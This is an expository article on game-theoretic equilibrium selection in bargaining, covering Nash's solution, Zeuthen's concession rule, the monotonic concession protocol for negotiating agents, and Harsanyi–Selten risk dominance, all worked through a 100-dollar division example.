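# Equilibrium selection in bargaining: risk dominance, the Harsanyi–Selten theory and its rivals

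## The bargaining problem and its many equilibria

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain from an agreement, several agreements are possible, and the parties rank them differently. Examples include a union and an employer settling a wage, or two states negotiating over trade. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no one could do better by changing only their own. In bargaining, almost any efficient division of the gains is a Nash equilibrium if both sides expect it, so the concept rules out very little. Theories of equilibrium selection propose grounds for expecting one equilibrium rather than another, and several of the best known grew out of work on bargaining.

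Nash gave the subject its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He asked how much satisfaction each of two people should expect from the opportunity to bargain, assuming both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

### Utility and the disagreement point

To answer that question, Nash needed a measure of how much each player wants each outcome. He took it from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory as a field. Their utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. The number for a lottery is the average of the numbers for its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, so the function also reflects the player's attitude to risk. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Doubling all of a player's utilities,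 or adding 7 to each, describes the same preferences, so we cannot tell from the numbers which of two players gains more.

A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs that the two players can reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is the pair they receive if they fail to agree. The players may also agree on a lottery, such as a coin toss between two divisions, so the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. An agreement requires the consent of both players, so either can cause disagreement alone (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). An agreement is efficient if no other available agreement gives one player more without giving the other less.

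The example used throughout is two players dividing 100 dollars, who get nothing if they fail to agree. Player 1's utility equals her money. Player 2's utility equals the square root of his, which makes him risk-averse. He is indifferent between 25 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing, since √25 = 5 is half of √100 = 10. If player 1 gets x dollars and player 2 gets the rest, their utilities are x and √(100 − x). The disagreement point is (0, 0). Kıbrıs presents the same problem with the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff.

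### The demand game and the unanimity game

Two simple games turn this problem into a pair of separate choices. In both, the players move at the same time and without collaborating, so the games are non-cooperative in the sense of Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

In the Nash demand game, each player makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a level of utility. If some available agreement satisfies both demands, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get the disagreement payoff. In the 100-dollar example, the players can name sums of money instead, and their demands are compatible if they add up to 100 dollars or less.

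The unanimity game is stricter than the demand game because each player names a complete agreement, which takes effect only if both name the same one. If one player asks for 40 when the other's demand leaves 50, the first player gets 40 in the demand game, but both get nothing in the unanimity game because they have named different divisions.

A player's best reply is a choice that gives the highest payoff against what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. The equilibrium is strict if each choice is the only best reply, so that either player would lose by deviating alone.

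Both games have a strict equilibrium at every efficient agreement that gives each player more than disagreement. Let d₁ and d₂ be the disagreement payoffs, and let (a, b) be any efficient pair of utilities with a > d₁ and b > d₂. Suppose player 2 demands b in the demand game.

- If player 1 demands a, she gets a.
- If she demands more than a, the demands are incompatible, because no available agreement gives her more than a while still giving him b. She gets d₁, which is less than a.
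- If she demands less than a, the demands remain compatible and she gets only the smaller amount.

So a is her only best reply to b and, by the same argument with the roles exchanged, b is his only best reply to a. In the unanimity game the proof is shorter, because a player who names a different agreement from the other player's gets the disagreement payoff.

So in the 100-dollar example, every division that gives player 1 more than 0 and less than 100 dollars is a strict equilibrium. If she expects him to demand 30, she should demand 70, and if she expects him to demand 95, she should demand 5. The games differ in how much a player loses by deviating. In the unanimity game, either player who deviates from the 70–30 division loses his or her whole share. In the demand game, player 1 also loses everything if she asks for 71, but she loses only one dollar if she asks for 69.

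### Equilibria that waste money

The demand game also has worse equilibria. Suppose both players demand the full 100 dollars. If Player 1 asks for 60 instead, the demands are still incompatible and she gets nothing. The only demand compatible with his is zero, which also gives her nothing. So she cannot raise her payoff above zero, and neither can he. This pair of demands is an equilibrium, though not a strict one, and it always ends in disagreement.

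In other equilibria, agreement fails only some of the time. These involve mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, cites work that found whole continua of them, including one in which both players mix between demands of 30 and 70. The probabilities can be reconstructed for two players who value money at face value: each demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. A demand of 30 always succeeds. A demand of 70 succeeds only when the other player demands 30, so it also yields 30 on average (70 × 3/7). Every other demand yields less, so neither player can gain by changing. Both demand 70 with probability 16/49, about a third of the time, and get nothing. With probability 9/49, both demand 30 and leave 40 dollars unclaimed.

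With the square-root utility of the 100-dollar example, player 1 now has to ask for 30 about 65 per cent of the time to keep player 2 indifferent between his two demands. Player 2 still asks for 30 about 43 per cent of the time. The players fail to agree about one time in five.

### Three answers to the 100-dollar example

Economists before Nash would not have been surprised that so many outcomes are possible. In 1881 F. Y. Edgeworth complained of an indeterminateness in "almost every species of social and political contract", a passage that Usher (2008) uses as the epigraph to *Mysterious Bargaining*. Economists usually held that the terms of a bargain depend on the parties' "bargaining ability", which nobody defined precisely. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), even von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that psychological traits outside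 their theory would determine the outcome.

Nash broke with this view. He assumed equal skill, so that skill could no longer explain anything, and asked what properties a reasonable solution should have. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list four requirements, now known as Nash's axioms:

- Efficiency: the players do not settle for an agreement when another would make both better off.
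- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of a player's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the solution is not among them, the solution stays the same.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It selects the agreement with the largest Nash product, which is the product of the two players' utility gains over the disagreement point. In the 100-dollar example the Nash product is x√(100 − x). Setting its derivative to zero gives 2(100 − x) = x, so player 1 gets 66.7 dollars and player 2 gets 33.3.

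The example can be used to illustrate the proof. Scale invariance lets us measure player 1's utility in units of 66.7 and player 2's in units of 5.77, which is √33.3, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available pair of utilities adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small enough chance of that pair, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1. We can therefore enlarge the problem to a symmetric region that contains all the original possibilities and has the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its upper edge. In the enlarged problem, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Since the original problem is part of the enlarged one and contains (1, 1), independence implies that (1, 1) is its solution too.

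Player 2 does badly because he dislikes risk. Nash noted that his solution gives the players equal money profits when money measures utility for both, which here would mean 50 dollars each. Player 1's share rises from 50 to 66.7 dollars only because player 2's utility function is curved. Equal division of the money is still a possible answer, but a rule that always divides it equally takes no account of attitudes to risk, which are the only difference between these two players.

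Independence has drawn the most criticism of Nash's axioms. Nash argued that two players who would agree on a particular bargain from a large set should be willing to rule out certain others in advance, since they would not choose them anyway. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the other three axioms but replaces independence with a monotonicity condition, and derives a different unique solution. Under this condition, a player should not end up with less if the set of possible agreements grows while the most that the other player could hope for stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which both players get the same fraction of the most they could hope for. In the example, player 1 could hope for a utility of 100 and player 2 for 10, so x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. This gives x = 61.8, and each player gets 61.8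 per cent of his or her best case.

| Rule | Player 1's dollars | Player 2's dollars | Player 2's utility | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 353.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 6.18 | 382.0 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 5.77 | 384.9 |

A small change to the example shows the disagreement over independence. Suppose a regulation forbids player 1 to take more than 66.7 dollars. The Nash solution is still available, so player 1 still gets 66.7 dollars, which is now the most she is allowed. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, her best case drops from 100 to 66.7 dollars, and her share falls from 61.8 to about 48. People who think a bargainer's best hopes should count will find the Nash solution too insensitive here, while those who think options nobody was going to choose should not matter will find the fall to 48 hard to justify.

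A persuasive list of axioms may be enough for an arbitrator who can impose a division. Kıbrıs distinguishes this use from the one Nash had in mind, in which the solution describes what bargainers will do. The axioms are incomplete for that second purpose. They fix an outcome by its properties, and as Binmore and colleagues note, this style of theory does not model the bargaining procedure. A player in the demand game has to choose a number. The axioms give her a reason to demand 66.7 only if she already believes that player 2 will demand 33.3, and they do not explain that belief.

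### Why a rational prediction has to be unique

Players who expect different equilibria can end up with nothing, even when both want to agree and each reasons correctly from what he or she expects. Suppose player 1 expects the Nash solution and demands 66.7 dollars, while player 2 expects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and demands 38.2. Each demand is part of a strict equilibrium, but together they exceed the 100 dollars available by 4.9, so neither player gets anything. If the expectations are reversed, player 1 demands 61.8 and player 2 demands 33.3, and about five dollars go unclaimed. In the unanimity game, both mismatches leave both players with nothing.

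Nash had already set out conditions that would prevent such a failure in his doctoral thesis. A rational prediction of play should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it and make use of it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) imagines a theorist who publishes a book recommending one strategy for each player in every game, and supposes that all players have read it. If player 1's recommended strategy were not a best reply to player 2's, she would know what he was going to do and would do something else, so the book's prediction would be wrong. A theory that remains correct when the players know it must therefore recommend a Nash equilibrium.

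The argument shows that a unique prediction must be an equilibrium, but not that a given equilibrium must be the prediction. This hardly matters in a game with a single equilibrium, because the players can work out the answer for themselves. In the demand game, however, player 1 should demand 66.7 if she expects player 2 to demand 33.3, which he will do if he expects her to demand 66.7. The same reasoning supports demands by player 1 of 50, 12 or 93, with player 2 demanding the remainder.

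A less ambitious theory could recommend a set of strategies rather than a single one. Van Damme examines this approach as rationalizability, which keeps every strategy that is a best reply to some belief about the other player, provided that the belief gives weight only to strategies that pass the same test. In the demand game, this rules out no demand x between 0 and 100, because x is a best reply to a demand of 100 − x, which is in turn a best reply to x. Two players who are rational, and who know that the other is rational, can still make any two demands in that range, including incompatible demands that leave them both with nothing.

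To make Nash's argument work for bargaining, a theory needs a rule that selects one equilibrium given the description of a game. Each player must be able to apply the rule independently and count on the other to apply the same one. Shared expectations can also come from outside such a theory, for instance from focal points, which are divisions that stand out to everyone. Nash's thesis also contained a second account of equilibrium, in which large populations play a game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies do well. This account does not require players to deduce anything, but it leaves open which equilibrium a population will reach.

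Some economists doubt that bargaining theory can determine a single outcome. Usher reads Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining as claiming that the problem is fundamentally indeterminate. Usher himself holds that confidence that people will strike a bargain must come from experience, because the formal models are too far from real negotiation to support it. Nash was more hopeful. In 1953 he acknowledged the "troublesome non-uniqueness" of the demand game and proposed slightly blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands. As the blurring shrinks to zero, only the Nash solution remains.

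## Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how two people who begin with incompatible demands might reach it. Twenty years earlier, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed an account of that process in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930). In his model, each side has made a proposal and must either give way or insist on it and risk a breakdown. Zeuthen expected the side less willing to run that risk to make the next concession.

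Zeuthen wrote before von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined utility. In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956), the economist John Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory using their definition. Harsanyi showed that the theory leads to the same agreement as Nash's, as Bishop recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964).

### Risk limits

Suppose that in the 100-dollar example player 1 proposes 80 dollars for herself and 20 for player 2, while player 2 proposes 40 for her and 60 for himself. If she accepts his proposal, she gets a utility of 40 for certain. If she insists on her own, she gets 80 if he gives way and nothing if he insists too. If he insists with probability p, her expected utility from insisting is 80 × (1 − p), which is more than 40 as long as p is below 0.50.

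That figure is her risk limit, the highest probability of breakdown she would accept rather than take the other side's offer. When disagreement gives both players zero, the general formula is:

risk limit = (utility of own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / utility of own proposal

A player's limit is the loss from giving way divided by the loss if the talks fail. Player 2 values his own proposal at √60 = 7.75 and hers at √20 = 4.47, so his limit is 3.27/7.75 = 0.42. This is lower than player 1's limit of 0.50, so he concedes under Zeuthen's rule.

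Each limit is a ratio of two differences in the same player's utility, so it stays the same if we change the unit or the zero point. We can therefore compare the two limits without comparing one player's utility with the other's. If a player's disagreement payoff is not zero, the denominator becomes the utility of the player's own proposal minus that payoff.

### Why the concessions lead to the Nash solution

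Let player 1's proposal give the two players utilities a₁ and a₂, and let player 2's proposal give them b₁ and b₂. Player 1 has the lower risk limit if

(a₁ − b₁)/a₁ < (b₂ − a₂)/b₂.

Harsanyi's result follows in three steps:

1. Write each side as 1 minus a fraction: 1 − b₁/a₁ < 1 − a₂/b₂.
2. Subtract 1 from both sides and change the signs, which reverses the inequality: b₁/a₁ > a₂/b₂.
3. Multiply both sides by a₁b₂, which is positive: b₁b₂ > a₁a₂.

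The last line compares the Nash products of the two proposals, so the player with the lower risk limit always has the proposal with the lower Nash product. In the example, the product is 357.8 for player 1's proposal and 309.8 for player 2's, so player 2 should concede by this comparison also.

The rule must also set the size of the concession. The version in *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss 2006) requires the player to concede just enough to make the other player's limit the lower one. Player 2 therefore needs a proposal with a Nash product above 357.8. If the players bargain in whole dollars, the smallest sufficient concession is to raise the offer to player 1 from $40 to $52. It is then player 1's turn to concede.

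| Player 1 asks for | Player 2 offers her | Her risk limit | His risk limit | Product of her proposal | Product of his proposal | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 357.8 | 309.8 | Player 2 |
| 80 | 52 | 0.350 | 0.354 | 357.8 | 360.3 | Player 1 |
| 79 | 52 | 0.342 | 0.339 | 362.0 | 360.3 | Player 2 |
| 79 | 53 | 0.329 | 0.332 | 362.0 | 363.3 | Player 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
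| 67 | 66 | 0.0149 | 0.0148 | 384.9 | 384.8 | Player 2 |

Each concession produces a proposal with a higher Nash product than any before it. The process can stop only when no higher product is available. In whole dollars, this happens when player 1 gets 67 and player 2 gets 33. With smaller units, the final division comes closer to the Nash solution, which gives player 1 66.7.

This result depends on the players making small concessions. If player 2 had moved from 40 to 45, his limit would still have been the lower one and he would have had to concede again. If he had jumped to 79, player 1 would have had the lower limit and would have accepted the offer, leaving player 2 with 21 dollars instead of 33.

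The outcome can also depend on the shape of the utility functions. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, note that the Nash product has a single peak if both utility functions are concave, meaning that neither player likes risk. Otherwise it can have several peaks, and bargainers who consider only small changes to their current offers may stop at a lower one.

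### Why should the lower limit decide?

A risk limit is a threshold, so a player can use it only with an estimate of how likely the other player is to insist. Player 2 should concede if he thinks the chance that player 1 will insist is above his limit of 42 per cent. If he thinks the chance is 10 per cent, he should insist, even though her limit is higher than his. Zeuthen's rule therefore needs a further reason for player 2 to expect player 1 to insist.

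Harsanyi tried to derive these expectations from four postulates, which Endriss lists. Both players follow the same strategy. Each correctly estimates the probability that the other will reject a given proposal. A player who would lose more by giving way is at least as likely to hold out. Finally, each player gives way exactly when doing so yields a higher expected utility.

If each player knows how likely the other is to hold out, three patterns of behaviour are consistent with maximising expected utility:

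- Player 1 holds out and player 2 gives way.
- Player 2 holds out and player 1 gives way.
- Both randomise, and each holds out with a probability equal to the other's risk limit. In the example, player 1 would hold out 42 per cent of the time and player 2 would hold out 50 per cent of the time.

So even two proposals allow several self-consistent answers, and Harsanyi had to choose among them. His other postulates rule out answers in which the player with the higher limit gives way. Suppose that player 1, with a limit of 0.50, gave way while player 2, with a limit of 0.42, held out for certain. If we raise player 2's stake until his limit is also 0.50, he must still hold out. The players are now in the same position, so player 1 must hold out too. Breakdown is then certain, and either player would do better by giving way.

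Endriss says that these postulates determine the rule "almost" uniquely. As he states them, they seem to allow the pattern in which both players randomise. In that pattern, each player's probability of holding out depends only on the other's limit, so it never falls when the player's own stake rises. Harsanyi also needed an assumption for the case of equal limits, in which both players concede.

In *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, also from 2006, Endriss questions Harsanyi's assumption that a player who accepts the other's proposal will get exactly that proposal, since both players might accept at once. If a coin toss settles such cases, the limits in the example fall to 0.33 and 0.27. Player 2's limit is still the lower one, and Endriss shows that this correction never changes who concedes.

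Thomas Schelling objected to the symmetry assumption. According to Innocenti (2008), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, Schelling drew attention to the paradoxical consequences of rational behaviour without rejecting it. In his RAND paper *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, he argued that the pure "moveless" bargaining game analysed by Nash and Harsanyi may not exist, or may differ from what theorists had supposed. Moves can matter a great deal, because if player 1 can bind herself to her demand of 80 dollars before player 2 acts, his best reply is to accept 20, even if his risk limit is higher than hers.

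Dias and Vetschera also object that each player worries that the other will quit the negotiation, yet neither considers quitting. If disagreement is the worst outcome for both, neither has a reason to quit, and the risk on which the rule depends disappears. Each player expects the other either to accept the current offer or to leave, although under the rule the other will often make a new offer instead.

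To repair the model, they assume that a player quits only if a better outside opportunity turns up during the talks. They also give each player a level of confidence, which reflects how close the player expects the outcome to be to his or her own offer. When both utility functions are concave, the process still reaches the Nash solution if the players are equally confident. Otherwise it reaches a weighted version, in which each player's utility gain is raised to a power proportional to that player's confidence. In the 100-dollar example, player 1 would get 80 dollars if she were twice as confident as player 2, and 50 if she were half as confident. The Nash solution therefore depends on the players being equally confident, which the description of the bargaining problem does not specify.

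### The monotonic concession protocol

Computer scientists found a use for Zeuthen's rule in programs that negotiate on behalf of their owners. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, considered two postmen who can shorten their rounds by exchanging letters. Their procedure, now called the monotonic concession protocol, works in rounds:

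- Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
- In each later round, an agent either repeats its last proposal or makes one that is better for the other agent.
- The agents reach agreement when one of them offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so with equally good proposals, a coin toss decides.
- If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation fails.

The protocol determines which moves are legal, and a strategy chooses among them. Under the Zeuthen strategy, an agent first makes the proposal that is best for itself. It then makes the smallest sufficient concession whenever its risk limit is lower than or equal to the other agent's. An agent can check whether the other has conceded using only its own utility function, but it needs to know the other's as well to calculate both risk limits.

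Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that the Zeuthen strategy is not an equilibrium when the players' risk limits are equal just before the last step. Suppose two players who value money at face value are dividing five 20-dollar notes, and each is asking for 60 dollars. Both have a risk limit of one third. If both follow the Zeuthen strategy, each concedes by offering the other 60, and a coin toss decides who gets the 60. Each then expects 50 dollars. But if player 1 knows that player 2 will concede, she can repeat her demand and get 60 for certain. Player 2 can reason the same way, and if both hold out they get nothing.

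Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore added a mixed strategy for the last step. In this example, each player concedes with probability 0.8. Holding out then yields 0.8 × 60 = 48 dollars on average, and conceding yields 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48, so neither player can gain by changing. There is a 4 per cent chance that both hold out and lose the money. If the postmen may propose lotteries over deals from the start, the original Zeuthen strategy is already an equilibrium.

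When the limits differ, the Zeuthen strategy is stable because the player with the higher limit will not move, so the other can only concede or cause a breakdown. But this is not a reason to prefer Zeuthen's rule to other conventions. If both players expect player 1 always to give way, she too loses by refusing. Endriss points out more generally that a combination of non-random strategies is stable if any single deviation from it leads to conflict, since conflict is the worst outcome for everyone.

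A much simpler procedure gives the same result. In the one-step protocol, each agent makes one proposal and the one with the higher Nash product takes effect, with a coin toss for ties. The best strategy is to propose the deal one likes most among those with the highest Nash product. This is stable and efficient, but Endriss asks why anyone would agree to use the protocol. Its rules already include the Nash product, so it offers no independent reason to expect the Nash solution.

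The concession protocol also has practical weaknesses. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, each postman would walk 8 metres if he worked alone, and honest negotiation saves each an average of 4 metres. If one hides a letter and delivers it secretly, his saving rises to 6 metres. When the agents can propose lotteries over deals, the same lie reduces his saving to 3.75 metres. Endriss found seven plausible definitions of a concession for three or more agents, and no single obvious extension of Zeuthen's rule. If the agent with the lowest risk limit must always concede, negotiations can stall when that agent has no effective concession to make.

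Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) later described the setting they had in mind, in which representatives of several companies meet and choose a protocol for their agents. The protocol did not need a unique equilibrium, because the designers could jointly choose a strategy and so settle which equilibrium their agents would reach.

Researchers still use Zeuthen's rule to model how people negotiate. Dias and Vetschera cite empirical studies of bargaining based on it, and *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) returns to the scheme of mutual compromises because axiomatic theories lack a constructive procedure. In automated negotiation, the rule is now mainly a textbook example. Mohammad, in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, says recent work concentrates on alternating offers and on procedures run by a trusted third party. The rule is still mathematically connected to alternating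 offers. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, shows that the two players' equilibrium proposals in that game have equal Nash products, so by Harsanyi's argument their risk limits are equal.

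## Risk dominance and why it picks the Nash solution

Zeuthen's rule compares two proposals, but it does not explain why either player should expect the other to insist. Harsanyi and the German economist Reinhard Selten later developed a comparison that applies to equilibria in general, which they called risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). When players have narrowed the possibilities to two equilibria but do not know which one the other expects, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice.

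### Three equivalent tests

Suppose the players in the 100-dollar example play the unanimity game but can name only two divisions. Division A gives 80 dollars to player 1 and 20 to player 2, and division B gives them 40 and 60. These were the opening proposals in the example of Zeuthen's rule. The table shows player 1's utility first.

| | Player 2 names A | Player 2 names B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names A | 80, 4.47 | 0, 0 |
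| Player 1 names B | 0, 0 | 40, 7.75 |

Both A and B are strict equilibria. A player's deviation loss is the amount lost by deviating from an equilibrium while the other player sticks to it. At A the losses are 80 and 4.47, and their product is 357.8. At B they are 40 and 7.75, and their product is 309.8. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other, so A risk-dominates B. This comparison of products was the original definition of risk dominance, and van Damme gives two equivalent ones.

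One of them adds up the players' risks. Player 1 should name A only if she thinks player 2 will name it too with a probability of at least 40/(80 + 40) = 0.33. At this break-even probability, both choices give her 26.7 on average. Player 2's is 7.75/(4.47 + 7.75) = 0.63. These probabilities measure how risky A is, because a player who needs more confidence in the other is taking a bigger chance. They add up to 0.97 for A, while the corresponding probabilities for B, 0.67 and 0.37, add up to 1.03. The equilibrium with the smaller sum risk-dominates the other, so here A risk-dominates B. Since the two sums always add up to 2, we only need to check which one is below 1.

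The remaining test compares the ranges of beliefs that support each equilibrium. We can draw all possible beliefs as a square, with the probability that player 1 names A along one side and the probability that player 2 names A along the other. A is best for both players if the first probability is above 0.33 and the second is above 0.63, a region with an area of 0.67 × 0.37 = 0.244. B is best for both in a region with an area of 0.33 × 0.63 = 0.211. In the rest of the square, the players' best choices do not match.

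A little algebra shows that the tests always agree. Let r₁ and r₂ be the break-even probabilities for A. The region for A is larger if

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) > r₁r₂.

Multiplying out the left-hand side reduces this to r₁ + r₂ < 1, which is the test of risks. r₁ is player 1's loss at B divided by the sum of her two losses, and 1 − r₁ is her loss at A divided by the same sum. The same holds for player 2, so the ratio of the two areas equals the ratio of the two products of losses.

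In a common shorthand, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if each player's strategy does best against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. This works when the game looks the same to both players, but it can fail in bargaining. If each player expected the other to choose by coin toss, player 1 would name A and player 2 would name B, and both would get nothing. Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, objects that risk dominance does not fit the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to go out together but prefer different outings, and proposes allowing other conjectures about how the opponent randomises. His objection applies to the shorthand. The product of losses takes both players' stakes into account and selects A here, although it gives a tie when the two equilibria are exact mirror images.

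### The four axioms

Adding the losses would make no sense, because the units of the two players' utilities are arbitrary. Harsanyi and Selten derived the product from four axioms for two-by-two games with two strict equilibria:

- Completeness: either A dominates B, or B dominates A, or neither dominates, and only one of these is true.
- Symmetry: if the game looks the same from both sides and the players prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium dominates.
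- Best-reply invariance: if the players have the same best replies to every belief in two games, the ranking is the same in both.
- Payoff monotonicity: if A dominates B or ties with it, and we raise one player's payoff at A while leaving all the others alone, then A dominates B.

The example above shows why these axioms lead to the product:

1. Lower player 1's utility at A from 80 to 69.3, which makes the two products of losses equal.
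2. Multiply all of player 2's utilities by 8.94. This does not affect his best replies. A now gives the players 69.3 and 40, and B gives them 40 and 69.3.
3. The players' positions are mirror images, so by symmetry neither equilibrium dominates. By best-reply invariance, this was also true before we rescaled player 2's utilities.
4. Raise player 1's utility at A back to 80. By monotonicity, A now dominates B.

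The same method works when a mismatch gives the players nonzero payoffs. Each player's best replies depend only on their break-even probability, so best-reply invariance lets us replace the payoffs at each equilibrium with the deviation losses and set the other payoffs to zero.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, call this set of axioms convincing. Monotonicity is hard to dispute, and completeness allows a tie. Symmetry follows from Harsanyi and Selten's broader principle that the solution should depend only on the game's mathematical structure. Someone who shares Schelling's interest in focal points could reject that principle, because a custom or a label can make one of two mirror-image equilibria stand out.

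Best-reply invariance is easier to criticize, because it ignores some payoff differences that players may care about. Suppose each player receives a bonus of 100 units of utility whenever the other names B. Neither player's own choice affects the bonus he or she receives, so their best replies do not change and A still risk-dominates B. But B now gives them 140 and 107.75, while A still gives them 80 and 4.47. A critic could reasonably say that both players now have a reason to expect B.

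Harsanyi and Selten's full solution violates the axiom of best-reply invariance because, as van Damme points out, it depends on comparing equilibrium payoffs. They ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in cases such as the stag hunt, where the equilibrium that is better for everyone is also riskier. The objection has less force in bargaining, because no efficient agreement is better for both players than another.

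### The unanimity game

In the full unanimity game, players can name any division. To compare two efficient agreements, suppose each player is sure the other will name one of the two but does not know which. Naming a third agreement would guarantee disagreement, so neither would do it. This leaves a two-by-two game like the one above.

If the players in this game choose different agreements, both get their disagreement payoffs. A player who deviates alone from an equilibrium therefore loses their whole gain from agreement, and the product of the two players' losses is the Nash product. One agreement risk-dominates another exactly when its Nash product is larger. So if a single agreement has the largest Nash product, it risk-dominates all the others.

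In the 100-dollar example, the Nash solution therefore risk-dominates equal division and every other division.

Risk dominance gives player 1 a reason to name the Nash solution, one that Nash's axioms did not provide. If she knows only that player 2 expects either the Nash solution or one particular alternative, the Nash solution is the safer choice. But the proof depends heavily on the rule that every mismatch leads to disagreement, and the demand game relaxes that rule.

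### Kamijo's theorem for the demand game

Harsanyi and Selten proved their result for the unanimity game. *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) extends it to the demand game, in which deviation losses are no longer the whole gain from agreement. The table compares the Nash solution with equal division. As before, demands are in dollars and entries are utilities.

| | Player 2 demands 33.3 | Player 2 demands 50 |
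|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 66.7 | 66.7, 5.77 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 demands 50 | 50, 5.77 | 50, 7.07 |

At the Nash solution, player 1 loses only 16.7 if she lowers her demand to 50, because the demands remain compatible. Player 2 loses all of his 5.77 if he raises his demand to 50. The product of these losses is 96.2. At equal division, player 1 loses 50 if she raises her demand to the Nash level, and player 2 loses 1.30 if he lowers his to the Nash level, so the product is 64.9. The Nash solution has the larger product, so it still risk-dominates equal division.

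These products are much smaller than the Nash products of 384.9 and 353.6, but they also differ by 31.3. Kamijo proves by algebra that the two differences are always equal, and we can also see why geometrically. Each Nash product is the area of a rectangle whose sides are the players' utility gains. The rectangles for the two agreements overlap in an area of 50 × 5.77 = 288.7, the product of the gains when both players make the lower demand. Removing this overlap leaves 96.2 of the first rectangle and 64.9 of the second, which are the products of losses. Since we subtract the same area from both, the larger Nash product always goes with the larger product of losses.

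Zeuthen's risk limits reappear in this game. Player 1 should demand 66.7 as long as she thinks the chance that player 2 will demand 50 is below her risk limit, 16.7/66.7 = 0.25. Player 2's limit is 1.30/7.07 = 0.18. The risks of the Nash solution are therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for her and 0.18 for him, and their sum, 0.93, is below 1 because his limit is lower than hers. Between two proposals, the risk-dominant equilibrium of the demand game is always the one reached when the player with the lower limit gives way.

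The players in the full demand game can also make other demands, but Kamijo shows that these make no difference. Suppose player 2 believes that player 1 will demand either 66.7 or 50.

- If he demands less than 33.3, he always gets his demand, but he could have had 33.3 just as safely.
- If he demands something between 33.3 and 50, he succeeds only when she demands 50, and then he could have had 50.
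- If he demands more than 50, he never succeeds.

So his best reply is always 33.3 or 50, and a similar argument applies to player 1.

For games with more than two strategies, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through a model of how players form their beliefs. Each player assumes that the probability the other assigns to his or her demand is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Player 2 will demand 33.3 if he thinks the chance that player 1 will demand 66.7 is above 0.18, so player 1 expects him to do so with probability 0.82. Demanding 66.7 then gives her about 54 on average, compared with a certain 50 if she demands 50. By the same reasoning, he expects her to demand 66.7 with probability 0.25, so demanding 50 gives him 5.30 on average, compared with a certain 5.77 if he demands 33.3. Both players therefore choose the Nash solution.

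Kamijo's theorem requires only that one agreement has the largest Nash product. The players do not have to be risk-averse. If several agreements share the largest product, they tie and risk-dominate the rest. But Kamijo compares only efficient agreements, so the theorem does not rule out demand-game equilibria that waste money.

### How much support this gives the Nash solution

Risk dominance matches the Nash solution partly because Harsanyi and Selten wanted their definition to reproduce Nash's result. They wrote that the Nash property is "not an unintended by-product of our theory" (quoted in van Damme and Carlsson). The axioms for two-by-two games do not mention bargaining, so anyone who accepts them on other grounds must also accept the product of losses. But these axioms do not determine how to compare equilibria in larger games, where the Nash solution helped guide the choice of definition.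 Kamijo's theorem is somewhat better evidence, because it applies the definition to a game in which the product of losses is not simply the Nash product.

The theorems also assume that the players know each other's attitudes to risk. If player 2 valued money at face value, the loss products in the unanimity game would be 2,222 for the 66.7–33.3 division and 2,500 for equal division, which would reverse the ranking. *Playing it Safe* (2023) considers risk dominance in general and gives a condition on the payoffs under which the selected equilibrium stays the same when players become more risk-averse.

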